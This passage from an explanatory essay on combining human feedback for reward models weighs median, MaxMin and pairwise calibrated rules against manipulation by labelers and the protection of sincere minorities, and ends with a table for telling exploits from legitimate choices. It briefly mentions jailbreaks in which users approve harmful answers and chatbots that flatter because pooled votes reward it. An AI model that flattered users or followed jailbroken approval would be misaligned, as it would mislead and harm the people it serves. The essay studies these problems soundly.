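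This reasoning holds only if the model can adjust every feature independently. In real text, features often conflict, as detail and brevity do. The method also has a limited number of comparisons from each labeler, so labelers can still gain slightly by lying. Collecting four times as many comparisons per labeler would halve the upper bound on that gain.

Robust aggregation can reduce quality. With k labelers, n comparisons from each and d features, the shortfall in average benefit is at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n), leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible replies. Adding labelers shrinks the first term but increases the second. Going from 10 labelers to 100 makes the second term ten times as large, unless each labeler also provides 100 times as many comparisons. The proofs cover only rewards that are a weighted sum of known features,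 so they don't directly apply to the neural networks that developers use as reward models.

Ordinary training may also be harder to manipulate than the worst cases suggest. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers labelers who always make the same choice when shown the same pair of replies. They can lie about which reply they prefer but not about how strongly. In that limit, standard preference training approaches a strategyproof rule that amounts to a separate vote on each issue.

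### What robust rules do to sincere minorities

Suppose that 60% of labelers slightly like jokes in replies and rate them 0.1, while 40% strongly dislike them and rate them −1. The mean is −0.34, so a model that maximised average benefit would avoid jokes. The median is 0.1, so a model that followed the median would include them. Using the median prevents manipulation if the 40% are exaggerating, but it overrides a serious complaint from a large minority if they are sincere.

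This also shows a gap in the guarantee from Kleine Buening and colleagues. Their proof that the method approaches the best policy assumes that the median gets closer to the mean as more labelers join. That is true if preferences are symmetric around the mean, but not if they are as lopsided as they are here.

Robust rules are easiest to justify when there is a right answer. If labelers are judging whether code is secure, an outlier is probably mistaken or lying, so giving that person less weight makes the result more accurate. Each of the regret bounds above also measures success against a single true reward. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that in many applications, disagreement reflects real differences in what people want.

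In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) make the pluralist objection that a single reward model turns a divided vote into a win for the majority, which further training then amplifies. They instead train several reward models and give each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two replies, the weighted share of reward models that prefer one matches the share of people who do. The developer trains a separate policy for each reward model. The system can then show several answers, let users choose a policy, or draw one at random according to the weights.

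In their experiments, these sets matched people's split votes better than the best possible single reward model could. But a calibrated set preserves exploits along with sincere views. If 5% of labelers always prefer going through the wall, up to 5% of the weight goes to reward models that score it higher. A system that draws policies at random would then inherit the exploit by design, using the glitch in about 5% of games.

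Halpern and colleagues also worry about extreme reward models, and they proved that a developer can remove the worst of them with a limited increase in calibration error. They measure how often a reward model disagrees with a randomly chosen person about a randomly chosen pair of replies. If the best possible reward model disagrees 5% of the time and the set's calibration errors are typically about one percentage point, one version of their theorem implies that reward models that disagree more than 67% of the time hold at most 10% of the weight. Removing them raises the typical calibration error to no more than about 11 points.

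This kind of removal misses many exploiters. Someone who votes dishonestly only about the wall disagrees with other people on very few pairs, so a reward model that represents their votes gets a low disagreement score, while a reward model for people who see many subjects very differently gets a high one. The developer could therefore remove the dissenting view and keep the exploit.

Another way to protect minorities is to choose whatever is best for the worst-off person or group, as MaxMin-RLHF does. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that labelers can manipulate this method too. Suppose Hugo now values detail and humour equally, at 0.5 each. If he and Dana are honest, style A gives each of them 0.5, while style B gives Dana 0.75 and Hugo 0.375, so the rule chooses A. If Dana pretends to dislike humour, A appears to give her nothing, which makes her look worst off, and the rule switches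 to B.

A small protected group is also easy to take over. Suppose a group has 20 genuine members among 1,000 labelers, and the developer uses the median within each group to limit the influence of liars. Twenty-one people who pose as members would be a majority of the group, though they are only about 2% of all labelers. To prevent this, the developer would need evidence of membership that doesn't come from the votes.

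Some rules avoid part of this conflict. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda-like averaging, including Condorcet rules, which choose any option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. In the earlier example with three clips of the gate, 60% of labelers preferred the clip in which the player finds the key to each of the others, so a Condorcet rule would choose that clip and still give the other 40% nothing.

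Whether dropping outliers is acceptable depends on why the developer consulted labelers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for labelers: extension, evidence and authority. If labelers extend the developer's own judgement, the developer can drop anyone who departs from the instructions. If their answers are evidence about a fact, answers from less reliable people should count for less. But if labelers have the authority to decide how the model behaves, dropping an outlier denies that person a say in the decision.

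Labelers can have authority only on behalf of the people they represent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors doesn't capture society's preferences. Protecting minorities among the contractors won't help groups from which the developer hired no one.

Some disagreement may not reflect any real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people often answer without having a stable view, and that developers should check for this before choosing how to combine answers. One check is to ask the same people again. If a 50–50 split comes from two firm camps, almost everyone will repeat their choice, but if it comes from people who answer at random, only about half will. The check wouldn't expose exploiters, who can repeat their answers as reliably as anyone.

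### Telling an exploit from a legitimate choice

A developer cannot tell from the votes alone whether a minority is exploiting the task. Four possible criteria are whether the behaviour defeats the task's purpose, how the contributor explains it, whether it harms others, and whether it could continue if everyone involved knew about it. The table applies these criteria to cases from earlier sections and to a labeler with a rare political view.

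| Case | Defeats the purpose? | Contributor's account | Harms others? | Survives disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing NetHack without armour | No | A harder challenge | No | Yes |
| Speedrunner's glitch in data for a dungeon explorer | Yes | Normal play under Any% rules | No | Yes |
| Contractor pasting in a chatbot's answers | Yes | Saving effort | Yes, the client pays for human work | No |
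| Contractor choosing the worst reply on purpose | Yes | Deliberate | Yes, if it makes the model worse | No |
| User approving a harmful answer after a jailbreak | Yes, if the model should be safe | Sincere approval | Depends on the request | No |
| Labeler with a rare political view | Depends on the task | Sincere belief | Not just by voting | Usually |

The task's purpose settles most cases in games and programming, where developers can say what they wanted. It helps less with politics and taste, because the developer chooses the purpose. If the stated aim is to give answers that most people like, every minority preference appears to defeat it.

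A contributor's account can reveal a legitimate aim that the data doesn't show, such as playing without armour for the challenge. But contributors can easily invent such an aim. The contractor who chose the worst replies admitted it to a journalist on condition of anonymity, and would have had good reason to tell the client something else. Accounts are more useful when the developer can check them, for example against the published rules of a speedrunning community.

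Harm to others depends partly on how the developer uses the data. A user who enjoys flattery harms nobody by choosing a flattering chatbot, but if the developer pools that user's votes with everyone else's, other people get flattery too. Judging feedback only by harm to others also overlooks harm to the contributor. The simulated gamblers in the experiments by Williams and colleagues sincerely rewarded replies that were bad for them, and a developer shouldn't train on those ratings just because nobody else suffered.

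Disclosure is the best of the four at detecting dishonesty. Speedrunners can openly admit to using glitches, whereas contractors who paste in chatbot answers lose their jobs when the client finds out. But some honest people have good reasons for secrecy, such as a labeler whose political or religious views could put them in danger. So the developer should ask whether the way someone produced their answers would still be acceptable if disclosed, not whether the person would state their views publicly.

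A developer can use the purpose criterion to decide whether a recording or label belongs in this particular dataset, and the disclosure criterion to help decide whether to trust the same person's other work. The speedrunner's glitches don't belong in data for a dungeon explorer, but there is no reason to distrust that player's honest games. The developer does have a reason to recheck every label from the contractor who chose the worst replies on purpose.
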